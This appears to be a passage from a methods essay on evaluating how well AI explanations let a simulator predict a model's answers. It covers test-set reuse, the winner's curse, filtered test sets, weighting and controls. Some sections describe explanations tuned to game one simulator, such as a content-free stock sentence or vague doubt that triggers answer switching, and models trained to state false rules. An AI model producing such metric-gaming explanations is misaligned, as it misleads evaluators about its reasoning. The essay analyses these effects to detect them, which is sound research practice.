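The Ladder guarantees that the published figure stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n items, its error is at most of the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), which grows much more slowly with k than the error of an ordinary leaderboard, which can be of the order of √(k/n). For 500 submissions and 2,000 items, the Ladder's expression is about 0.19 before an unspecified constant, too large to be useful by itself. The algorithm did much better in practice. Under attack on 4,000 labels, its error was no larger than chance would produce among that many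 random lists. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a contest on photo quality, it gave nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A research group in which several people tune prompts separately and share their results has the same problem.

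Both algorithms could handle simulatability gain, because it is an average of per-item scores, each −1, 0 or 1. NSG is a ratio, so a team would have to query the gain and the baseline error rate separately.

### Why heavily used test sets have held up

Researchers have found much less damage from reuse than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the second ImageNet described earlier and a second CIFAR-10, a smaller set of labelled pictures. Researchers had tuned classifiers on both original test sets for almost ten years. Accuracy fell on the new pictures, and the team considered three possible reasons: earlier researchers had fitted their models to the old test pictures, the new pictures were different in kind, or the new sample was unlucky. They judged the new sets large enough to rule out bad luck.

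To separate the other two, they compared many models. If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

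The rule for choosing pictures moved scores by more than ten points, far more than a decade of tuning, which did little visible harm. By including only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Anyone who builds a filtered test therefore has reason to be wary of how the selection rule affects scores.

In a larger study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests on the platform Kaggle and reached a similar conclusion about reuse. Contestants saw their scores on a public part of each test set, while a private part decided the winner. The public and private scores were close in most contests, and even among the best submissions they typically differed by less than 1 point of accuracy.

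One of the exceptions was a contest with a public test set of only 90 items. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. In a third, the organizers had not split the data into comparable halves. Filtered explanation tests are also often small, and several items may come from one source, as in CHIVE, where a single investigation supplies up to four claims.

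The good results may be partly due to similarity between models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments on image classifiers, that a test set can be reused more times before it becomes unreliable when the models tested on it make similar predictions. Ten nearly identical models are less likely than ten unrelated ones to include one that scores well by chance. The paper leaves open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

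A disagreement filter could remove some of this protection. Suppose two prompts lead a simulator to different predictions on 5% of 10,000 candidate items. If the filter keeps 2,000 items, including all 500 where the predictions differ, they differ on 25% of the filtered set. If one prompt then yields 100 more correct predictions than the other, possibly by chance, its lead is 1 percentage point on all the candidates and 5 points on the filtered set.

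Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation for the mild overfitting. Many researchers use a test set only to check whether their latest system scores well above the previous best, which has the same effect as the Ladder. An automated search, however, can compare hundreds of prompts and act on every small difference.

### The winner's curse

Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates the winner's performance even without any tuning, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The legal test set that Hase and Potts used has 320 questions, so the standard error of a score is 2.4 points at 75% accuracy. If a team tried 20 equally good prompts on those questions and the scores varied independently, the highest score would exceed the prompt's true accuracy by 4.5 points on average. If the scores had a correlation of 0.8, the excess would still be 2 points, which is about the size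 of the gains from explanations on Hase and Potts's model-written questions. Hase and Potts did not choose prompts this way, but a team that did could report a gain of that size without any real improvement.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) measured the effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on that sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full benchmark and subtracted it from the leader's score. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because ordinary resampling is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

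On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software problems, the top two of 173 models tied at 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Thirteen models, including the top two, were too close to separate. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

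This method could correct a ranking of task models by simulatability gain if all of them answered the same questions. It does not fit CHIVE, where each task model has its own set of items. It also corrects only for selecting the top-scoring model, not for any earlier tuning.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the choice among tuned prompts. Their method, SIREN, starts once the search has produced a shortlist. It randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half, uses one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. They tested it on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models and two search methods. The best prompt's score on the whole pool was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was between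 −0.20 and +0.08.

Those figures overstate the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues compared every method with the true value of SIREN's own weighted mixture. With their settings, a prompt that scored 5 points higher than another received only about 5% more weight, so the mixture was close to a plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt may really be better than that average. Another method in the study gives a fairer estimate because it picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's score on the whole pool, for both subjects and both search methods. Reusing the questions therefore raised the score by somewhat less than a point in this experiment.

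Some of a tuned prompt's advantage may also be specific to one model. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested prompts for classification tasks such as recognizing toxic comments, measuring accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst. On one dataset, the best of 36 prompts improved this accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would give the best of 36. Elsewhere, four optimized prompts produced statistically significant gains on Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. None of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse. If a gain came from lucky selection, it would shrink towards zero on another model, not become a clear loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma.

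### Explanations that fit one simulator

A faithfulness test similarly depends on the simulator. If a team tunes explanations until one simulator predicts well, the explanations may describe the task model better, or they may exploit that simulator's tendencies. The team can't tell which happened by adding test items, because the simulator has the same tendencies on every item.

The simulators used by Mayne and colleagues, for example, predicted too many changes. Suppose the task model keeps its answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and a tuned prompt makes it end every explanation with a stock sentence saying that small differences would not affect its answer. The sentence contains no information about any particular case, but it halves the number of changes the simulator predicts. The table uses invented rates to show the effect on a simulator that predicts changes too often and on one less prone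 to this error.

| | Simulator used for tuning | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a change when the answer stays the same | 30%, falling to 15% | 5%, falling to 2.5% |
| Predicts a change when the answer does change | 60%, falling to 30% | 50%, falling to 25% |
| Accuracy before the stock sentence | 68% | 86% |
| Accuracy after it | 74% | 83% |

The sentence adds 6 points with the simulator used for tuning and subtracts 3 with the new one. A real reversal of this kind occurred in CHIVE, where trained explanations helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones.

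Training on a disagreement-filtered set will also reward explanations that merely make the simulator doubt its own answer, because switching is always correct when there are two possible answers and the models disagree. Suppose the two models agree on 800 of 1,000 two-answer questions, and the simulator normally predicts its own answer. If vague, doubtful explanations make it switch 30% of the time, its accuracy rises from 0% to 30% on the 200 disagreements but falls from 80% to 62% on the full pool. New questions that passed the same filter would show the same false improvement.

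Training gives such habits many chances to emerge. For model-written questions, Hase and Potts sampled 16 chains of thought per question in each round. With 1,000 questions and six rounds, one simulator would judge 96,000 of them, not counting rewrites. If all the samples for a question failed, the rewriting model had up to ten attempts, and at best 70% to 80% of these searches succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 11% to 15% per attempt would produce that result. Some rewrites may therefore have passed because a small change in wording happened to change the simulator's prediction, and training then treated them as good examples. There is no direct evidence of how often this happened.

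### What would reveal the fit

Tests with new items, new simulators and unfiltered items each reveal a different problem. Hase and Potts ran some of these tests, and ran more of them on planted cues than on model-written questions.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Model-written questions | Planted cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same dataset | Memorized questions | Run | Run |
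| New datasets or new cues | Habits tied to one kind of material | Not reported | Run |
| A simulator not used in training | Habits that exploit one simulator | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unfiltered questions | Gains that depend on the filter | Not reported | No disagreement filter used |

The value of testing on new questions is clearest in an experiment with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. After training on such cues, the model did perfectly on the training questions, but its G-mean on test questions rose only from 53% to 57%. The same kind of training with cues that argue for an answer raised the test G-mean from 34% to 72%. A researcher who looked only at the training questions would have thought that the training had worked in both cases.

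The successful training on cues also carried over to other material. After Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with planted cues, its G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on three datasets it had not trained on, covering science, everyday ethics and medicine. Memorized questions can't explain gains that large. Hase and Potts also say they did not tune their training settings to improve performance, which left less room to choose settings that suited the test questions. The gains of 1 or 2 points on model-written questions have narrower support, since the only new material used to check them was more questions that had probably passed the same filter.

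Separate training runs used three different simulators (Qwen3-235B-A22B, deepseek-v3-0324 and deepseek-v4-flash), and the method worked with all three on planted cues. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one particular simulator. But each trained model might still have learned to suit the simulator it was trained with. A researcher could test this by scoring each model's explanations with one of the other simulators. The explanations already exist, so the test requires only new predictions, made with and without the explanation.

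A smaller gain with a new simulator may only reflect that simulator's higher baseline, so it does not by itself prove that the explanations exploited the old one. Researchers should use both simulators to score the explanations from before and after training. If training raised the helpful rate for the old simulator but not for the new one, or raised the harmful rate only for the new one, training probably fitted the explanations to the old simulator. The new simulator should come from a different family, although simulators from different companies can still behave similarly.

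### When the simulator has chosen the items

The proofs for Thresholdout and the Ladder assume that the holdout items are independent random draws from the population the researcher cares about. If items entered the test because the simulator failed on them, this assumption is already false when the team submits its first prompt.

The algorithms still offer some protection if the team applies one fixed rule to each candidate separately. The kept items are then random draws from the population of items that pass the filter, and the algorithms can protect a score for that population, but they can't bring it closer to the score for the pool. In the example with doubtful explanations, Thresholdout could correctly confirm an accuracy of 30% on new disagreements, up from zero, even though accuracy on ordinary questions had fallen by 18 points.

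Even this limited guarantee disappears if the team tunes a prompt, collects the items the simulator still gets wrong, and tunes and tests on those. The new items depend on the tuned prompt, which depends on the earlier scores. Each round also begins with the simulator's latest failures, so a low score at the start of the second round does not mean the explanations have become worse.

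## Designing, correcting and reporting a filtered test

A researcher can include many surprising questions in a test without losing the rest of the candidate pool. The steps below are in the order a researcher has to decide them. Numbers not taken from a source are invented to show the arithmetic.

### Name the population first

The researcher first writes down which population of questions the score should describe. It could be all the variants that a language model would write for a given set of questions, or the cases that an auditor's own model failed to predict. The same explanations can help in one population and mislead in the other, and the choice of population determines how the researcher should weight the results.

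Mayne and colleagues gave their seven datasets equal weight, so their overall scores average over medical records, business data and self-driving car dilemmas. Equal weights are sensible for comparing models, but NSG varied widely between the datasets, so a hospital would want an average that gives the medical ones more weight.

The description should also identify the simulator and the text that counts as the explanation. When Mayne and colleagues tested the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user gave a higher NSG than the models' chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

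### Decide whether filtering is worth it

The usual argument for filtering is statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. The simulator predicts each answer twice, so the natural significance test compares the number of predictions that explanations correct with the number they spoil. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and its approximate form is

z = (corrected − spoiled) ÷ √(corrected + spoiled)

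A z above about 2 is conventionally significant. Predictions that stay the same don't appear in the formula, although they do affect the size of the gain. A test set full of easy questions therefore contains many items that provide no evidence about whether explanations help more often than they harm.

The next table shows how many questions a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, assuming a helpful rate of 40% and a harmful rate of 5%.

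| Baseline error rate | Corrected | Spoiled | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 4% | about 590 |
| 30% | 12% | 3.5% | about 170 |
| 60% | 24% | 2% | about 40 |

Building a set of 40 questions with a 60% error rate from a pool with a 20% error rate requires screening about 120 candidates, which is still far fewer than 590.

Some of this advantage is an illusion. In the earlier example with a pool of 1,000 questions, explanations corrected 80 predictions and spoiled 40, so z is 3.7. Filtering left all 80 corrected predictions but only about 7 spoiled ones, which raises z to 7.8. The evidence looks twice as strong only because the filter removed about 33 cases in which an explanation did harm.

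For short questions with fixed answers, the extra power from filtering is rarely worth this distortion. According to Hase and Potts, a small experiment costs about $6.25, including training a model on 800 questions and testing it on 800 more. A few hundred more test questions would cost little by comparison. Even where filtering is worthwhile, as with CHIVE's costly investigations, the researcher should keep a sample of the unsurprising items.

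### Sample from both groups and weight the results

Suppose a pool has 10,000 candidate questions. The task model and the filter model disagree on 2,200 and agree on the other 7,800. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from each group instead of discarding the agreements. The measured gain is +0.30 on the disagreements and −0.03 on the agreements.

The plain average of the two gains is 0.135, but it treats the groups as equally common. Weighting each group by its size in the pool gives

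pool gain = (2,200 × 0.30 + 7,800 × (−0.03)) ÷ 10,000 = 0.043

So the explanations add about 4 points in the pool, less than a third of what the plain average suggests.

This is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, a method for which Horvitz and Thompson gave a general formula in 1952. Each sampled item gets a weight of one divided by its probability of entering the sample. For a disagreement, that probability was 500 ÷ 2,200, so each one represents 4.4 questions in the pool. For an agreement, it was 500 ÷ 7,800, so each one represents 15.6. The researcher can apply the same weights to the four possible outcomes. These counts are consistent with the two gains above.

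| Prediction without and with the explanation | Disagreements | Agreements | Estimate for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 180 | 5 | 870 |
| Right, then wrong | 30 | 20 | 444 |
| Right both times | 170 | 455 | 7,846 |
| Wrong both times | 120 | 20 | 840 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Explanations would spoil 444 predictions in the pool, and 312 of these come from the agreements, which an ordinary disagreement filter discards. The table also gives the pool's NSG, which is 25% (426 net corrections divided by 1,710 baseline errors). Without the weights, it would be 42% (135 ÷ 325). The researcher should weight the counts before dividing. Averaging the two groups' NSGs (+50% and −60%) would give a meaningless figure.

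With these counts, the standard error of the pool gain is about 1.0 points, compared with 1.1 for a random sample of 1,000 questions. Oversampling the disagreements therefore improves precision about as much as adding 400 questions to the random sample. It helps more if the researcher also wants to study the surprising cases, because the sample contains 500 disagreements instead of about 220.

The agreements need to make up a reasonable share of the sample. If the researcher drew only ten of them, each would represent 780 questions, and one spoiled prediction would move the pool estimate by almost 8 points.

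### Log every draw

The accuracy of the weights depends on an accurate record of how each item got into the sample. The log should include every candidate, both models' answers, the group it fell into, its probability of selection and whether the researcher used it. It should also list the draws used for selection separately from those used for scoring.

Searching until the models disagree, as Hase and Potts did, makes those probabilities hard to know. The right weight for a question depends on how often its variants cause disagreement, and a search that stops at the first disagreement provides very little information about that rate.

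A researcher can avoid the problem by generating a fixed number of variants for every question, say three, and having both models answer them all. The researcher can then sample from complete lists of the disagreements and agreements. If the search has to stop early to save money, the researcher should at least mark the first variant of each question in the log. These are an unfiltered sample of what the language model writes, so they need no weights.

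Weighting does nothing to protect a test that a team reuses while tuning its prompts. That requires a separate safeguard such as Thresholdout.

### What remains if the agreements are gone

Inverse-probability weighting fails when a group had no chance of selection, because the formula would require dividing by zero. A researcher who had kept only the disagreements in the example could calculate that these contribute 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.066 to the pool gain. The contribution of the other 78% of the pool would be unknown, however the disagreements were weighted.

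The researcher can still calculate bounds. A gain can't be below −1 or above +1, so with no information about the agreements, the pool gain lies between −0.714 and +0.846. Measuring the baseline on the agreements narrows this range and requires no explanations. If the simulator is right on 95% of them, explanations can spoil at most 95% of the predictions and correct at most 5%:

lowest pool gain = 0.066 − 0.78 × 0.95 = −0.675

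highest pool gain = 0.066 + 0.78 × 0.05 = +0.105

Explanations can add at most 10.5 points in the pool, even though they added 30 on the disagreements. This upper bound is more useful than the lower bound, which allows for explanations that make every correct prediction wrong.

In the disagreement sample, explanations turned 30 of 200 correct predictions into wrong ones, or 15%. If we assume that this rate is no higher on the agreements, the lower bound on the pool gain rises to −0.045. The assumption is plausible, since predictions on easy questions should be harder to overturn, but the range from −0.045 to +0.105 still includes zero.

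Collecting a few agreements is much more effective. If the researcher samples 100 of them and again finds a gain of −0.03, the estimate for the pool is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. Those 100 questions narrow the range of uncertainty from 78 points to about 7.

### Filter with one family, score with others

The filter model should not be the only simulator. If it is, the test concentrates that model's mistakes, and a good score may only mean that the explanations suit that simulator. With three model families, the researcher can filter with each in turn and score with the other two. If the gain depends heavily on which family did the filtering, readers should know that before comparing task models.

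Filtering with one simulator and testing with another keeps the second simulator's chance errors, and errors peculiar to it, from affecting the selection. The set is still far from neutral for the second simulator, because models share many errors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that three simulators from different companies, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, made the same prediction about 85% of the time. Suppose two simulators agree that often on two-answer questions and each is right 70% of the time. They disagree on 15% of questions, so each is wrong alone on 7.5% and both are wrong on 22.5%. If the researcher keeps only the questions the first simulator gets wrong, the second will be wrong on 75% of them, compared with 30% of the full pool.

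A very different filter model may not solve this either. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a test of yes/no questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as power seeking and sycophancy. For each topic, GPT-4 wrote several hundred question templates, and the researchers kept the 15 on which the filter model generalized worst. The filter model was logistic regression, a simple statistical method. GPT-4 was also the simulator. It saw ten similar questions and the task model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicted how likely the task model was to answer yes to a new question.

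None of the explanation methods consistently improved on the control without explanations. Mills and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual probabilities, so lower scores are better. For one task model, GPT-4 scored 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it scored 0.08 without them and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. Logistic regression scored 0.11 and 0.09 respectively, so GPT-4 was barely better than the method they had filtered against. The templates that were hard for logistic regression were apparently hard for GPT-4 too, although only scores on the rejected templates could show how much the filter contributed.

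Using several simulators also reduces the influence of any unusual one. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, explanations gave small gains for three of the four simulators, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse. The five simulators that Mayne and colleagues used ranked the 18 task models fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages over any four of the five agreed at 0.95, but that figure overstates the consistency because any two such groups share three simulators. The researcher should publish each simulator's results as well as the average.

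### Add controls that replace the explanation

A gain over the baseline shows that the added text helped, but not which part of it did. Control texts can narrow this down.

The simplest control is a shuffled explanation, which the task model wrote for a different question that it answered the same way. It has the usual style and length but contains no reasoning about the current case. If shuffled explanations produce much of the gain, the simulator is probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. A shuffled explanation may also disrupt the simulator's predictions because it describes the wrong patient, so a neutral text of similar length is a useful second control.

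Mayne and colleagues used a stricter control to test for self-knowledge: another model's explanation of the same answer. They excluded simulators related to either model. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, entry-level position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a version of the case in which the employee had more education and had stayed longer. All five simulators predicted a model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

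Suppose the task model's own explanations add 30 points, another model's add 26 and shuffled ones add 12. Then about 12 points come from having any explanation at all, 14 from the explanation discussing the case, and only 4 from something specific to the task model. Those 4 points are the best evidence of self-knowledge.

This control drops questions on which no other model gave the same original answer. If the filter selects for surprising original answers, as CHIVE's does, the control could drop many of the most interesting questions, so the researcher should report how many it drops.

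The researcher should also score the opposite-answer rule, which always picks the opposite of one's own answer and doesn't use the explanation. On two-answer questions, this rule scores 100% in a set made up only of disagreements, 50% in a sample with equal numbers of disagreements and agreements, and 22% when the results are weighted to match the example pool. Keeping the agreements therefore removes most of the reward for abandoning one's own answer.

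Tests that hide the answer labels need another control. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines tests that replace class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that a simulator has to learn from the explanations instead of solving the task by itself. As a control, the researchers used an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for. It scored higher than every other method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the task model decides. Any test with hidden labels should include a control like this and require genuine explanations to outscore it.

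A researcher can check the whole test with task models whose explanations are known to be good or bad. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules. They trained some to state the real rule and others to state a false one confidently, and gave the rest no training in explanation. A language model then read ten of a small model's decisions and predicted others. Adding the small model's explanations changed the language model's accuracy as follows.

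| What the model learned to explain | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The real rule | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so only the first difference is clear. A researcher could apply a proposed filter to models like these and check whether the test still ranks the three groups in this order. A filter that keeps only baseline errors would fail this check, because false explanations could no longer score below zero.

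### Report the groups separately

Questions can also be divided by whether the classifier was right or wrong, instead of by disagreement. Hase and Bansal balanced their test this way so that participants couldn't succeed by always guessing the true label. They also required a prediction for every input, so that an explanation method couldn't look good by applying only to a few convenient cases.

A simulator can still score well on a balanced test by making the same mistakes as the task model. The tests in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the task model, so always giving the true label would score only 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%. They must have matched at least 40% of the task model's errors without any information about the task model.

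*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends oversampling the task model's errors because this spreads out the scores and brings out behaviour specific to that model. This is sound as long as the researcher then weights the results to match the error rate in the full pool. Suppose explanations add 20 points when the task model is wrong and subtract 2 when it is right. In a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gain is 9 points. If the task model is right on 90% of the pool, the weighted gain is only 0.2 points.

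Leakage-adjusted simulatability gives equal weight to leaking and non-leaking items. Hase and colleagues chose equal weights to keep the larger group from dominating the score, but a small group can contribute most of the error. If only 30 of 1,000 explanations don't leak, and the gain has a typical standard deviation of 0.5 per item, those 30 alone give the final score a margin of error of about 9 points. The groups also depend on the explanations, so two task models can have different items in each group even when they answer the same questions.

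It is safer to define the groups in a filtered test before anyone generates explanations. Besides disagreement and correctness, it is useful to group items by whether the task model's answer changed between the original and counterfactual questions, because simulators tend to predict too many changes. A paper should report the four outcome counts for each group, and give the weights along with the weighted total.

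### What to publish

A reader can check or correct a filtered score if the researcher publishes five things. The table applies this list to the CHIVE results for Gemma 3 27B in *Would this change your answer?*

| Information needed | CHIVE, with Gemma 3 27B as the task model |
|---|---|
| Pool size and source | 4,714 prompts, from a collection that is 91% WildChat; 400 to 8,000 characters long |
| Share kept | 1,408 investigations, which gave 4,433 claims; 1,294 claims left after the quality filters |
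| Filter model and rule | Claude Opus 4.6; unexpectedness of at least 3 out of 5, in at least 30% of responses |
| Four outcome counts for each simulator | Not available from the main score, AUROC |
| Results with and without the filter | Available for the quality filters, but not for the surprise screen |

The first three entries are unusually complete, but the share of prompts kept is still unclear. The 1,408 investigations are 30% of the prompts, while the researchers' cost estimate mentions 1,700 to 2,000 verified investigations per run, or 36% to 42%. A count at every stage would explain the difference.

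The outcome counts matter because the tools' net effect was close to zero. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's AUROC was about 0.01 lower than without a tool, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That figure doesn't show how many predictions the tool corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected many, its output may contain useful information that a better simulator could learn to separate from the rest. A researcher could get the counts by treating any probability above 50% as a prediction that the edit matters.

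The list also shows that Opus 4.8 was both the main simulator and the model that had chosen which experiments to turn into claims. It chose the two most informative about the cause and two that refuted plausible alternatives.

Weighting can't extend CHIVE's result to all 4,714 prompts, because a prompt rated 1 or 2 had no chance of selection. The claims from each investigation have a similar problem, since Opus picked the experiments by judgement, not at random. In a new run, researchers could fix both problems by investigating a random sample of low-rated prompts and choosing some experiments at random.
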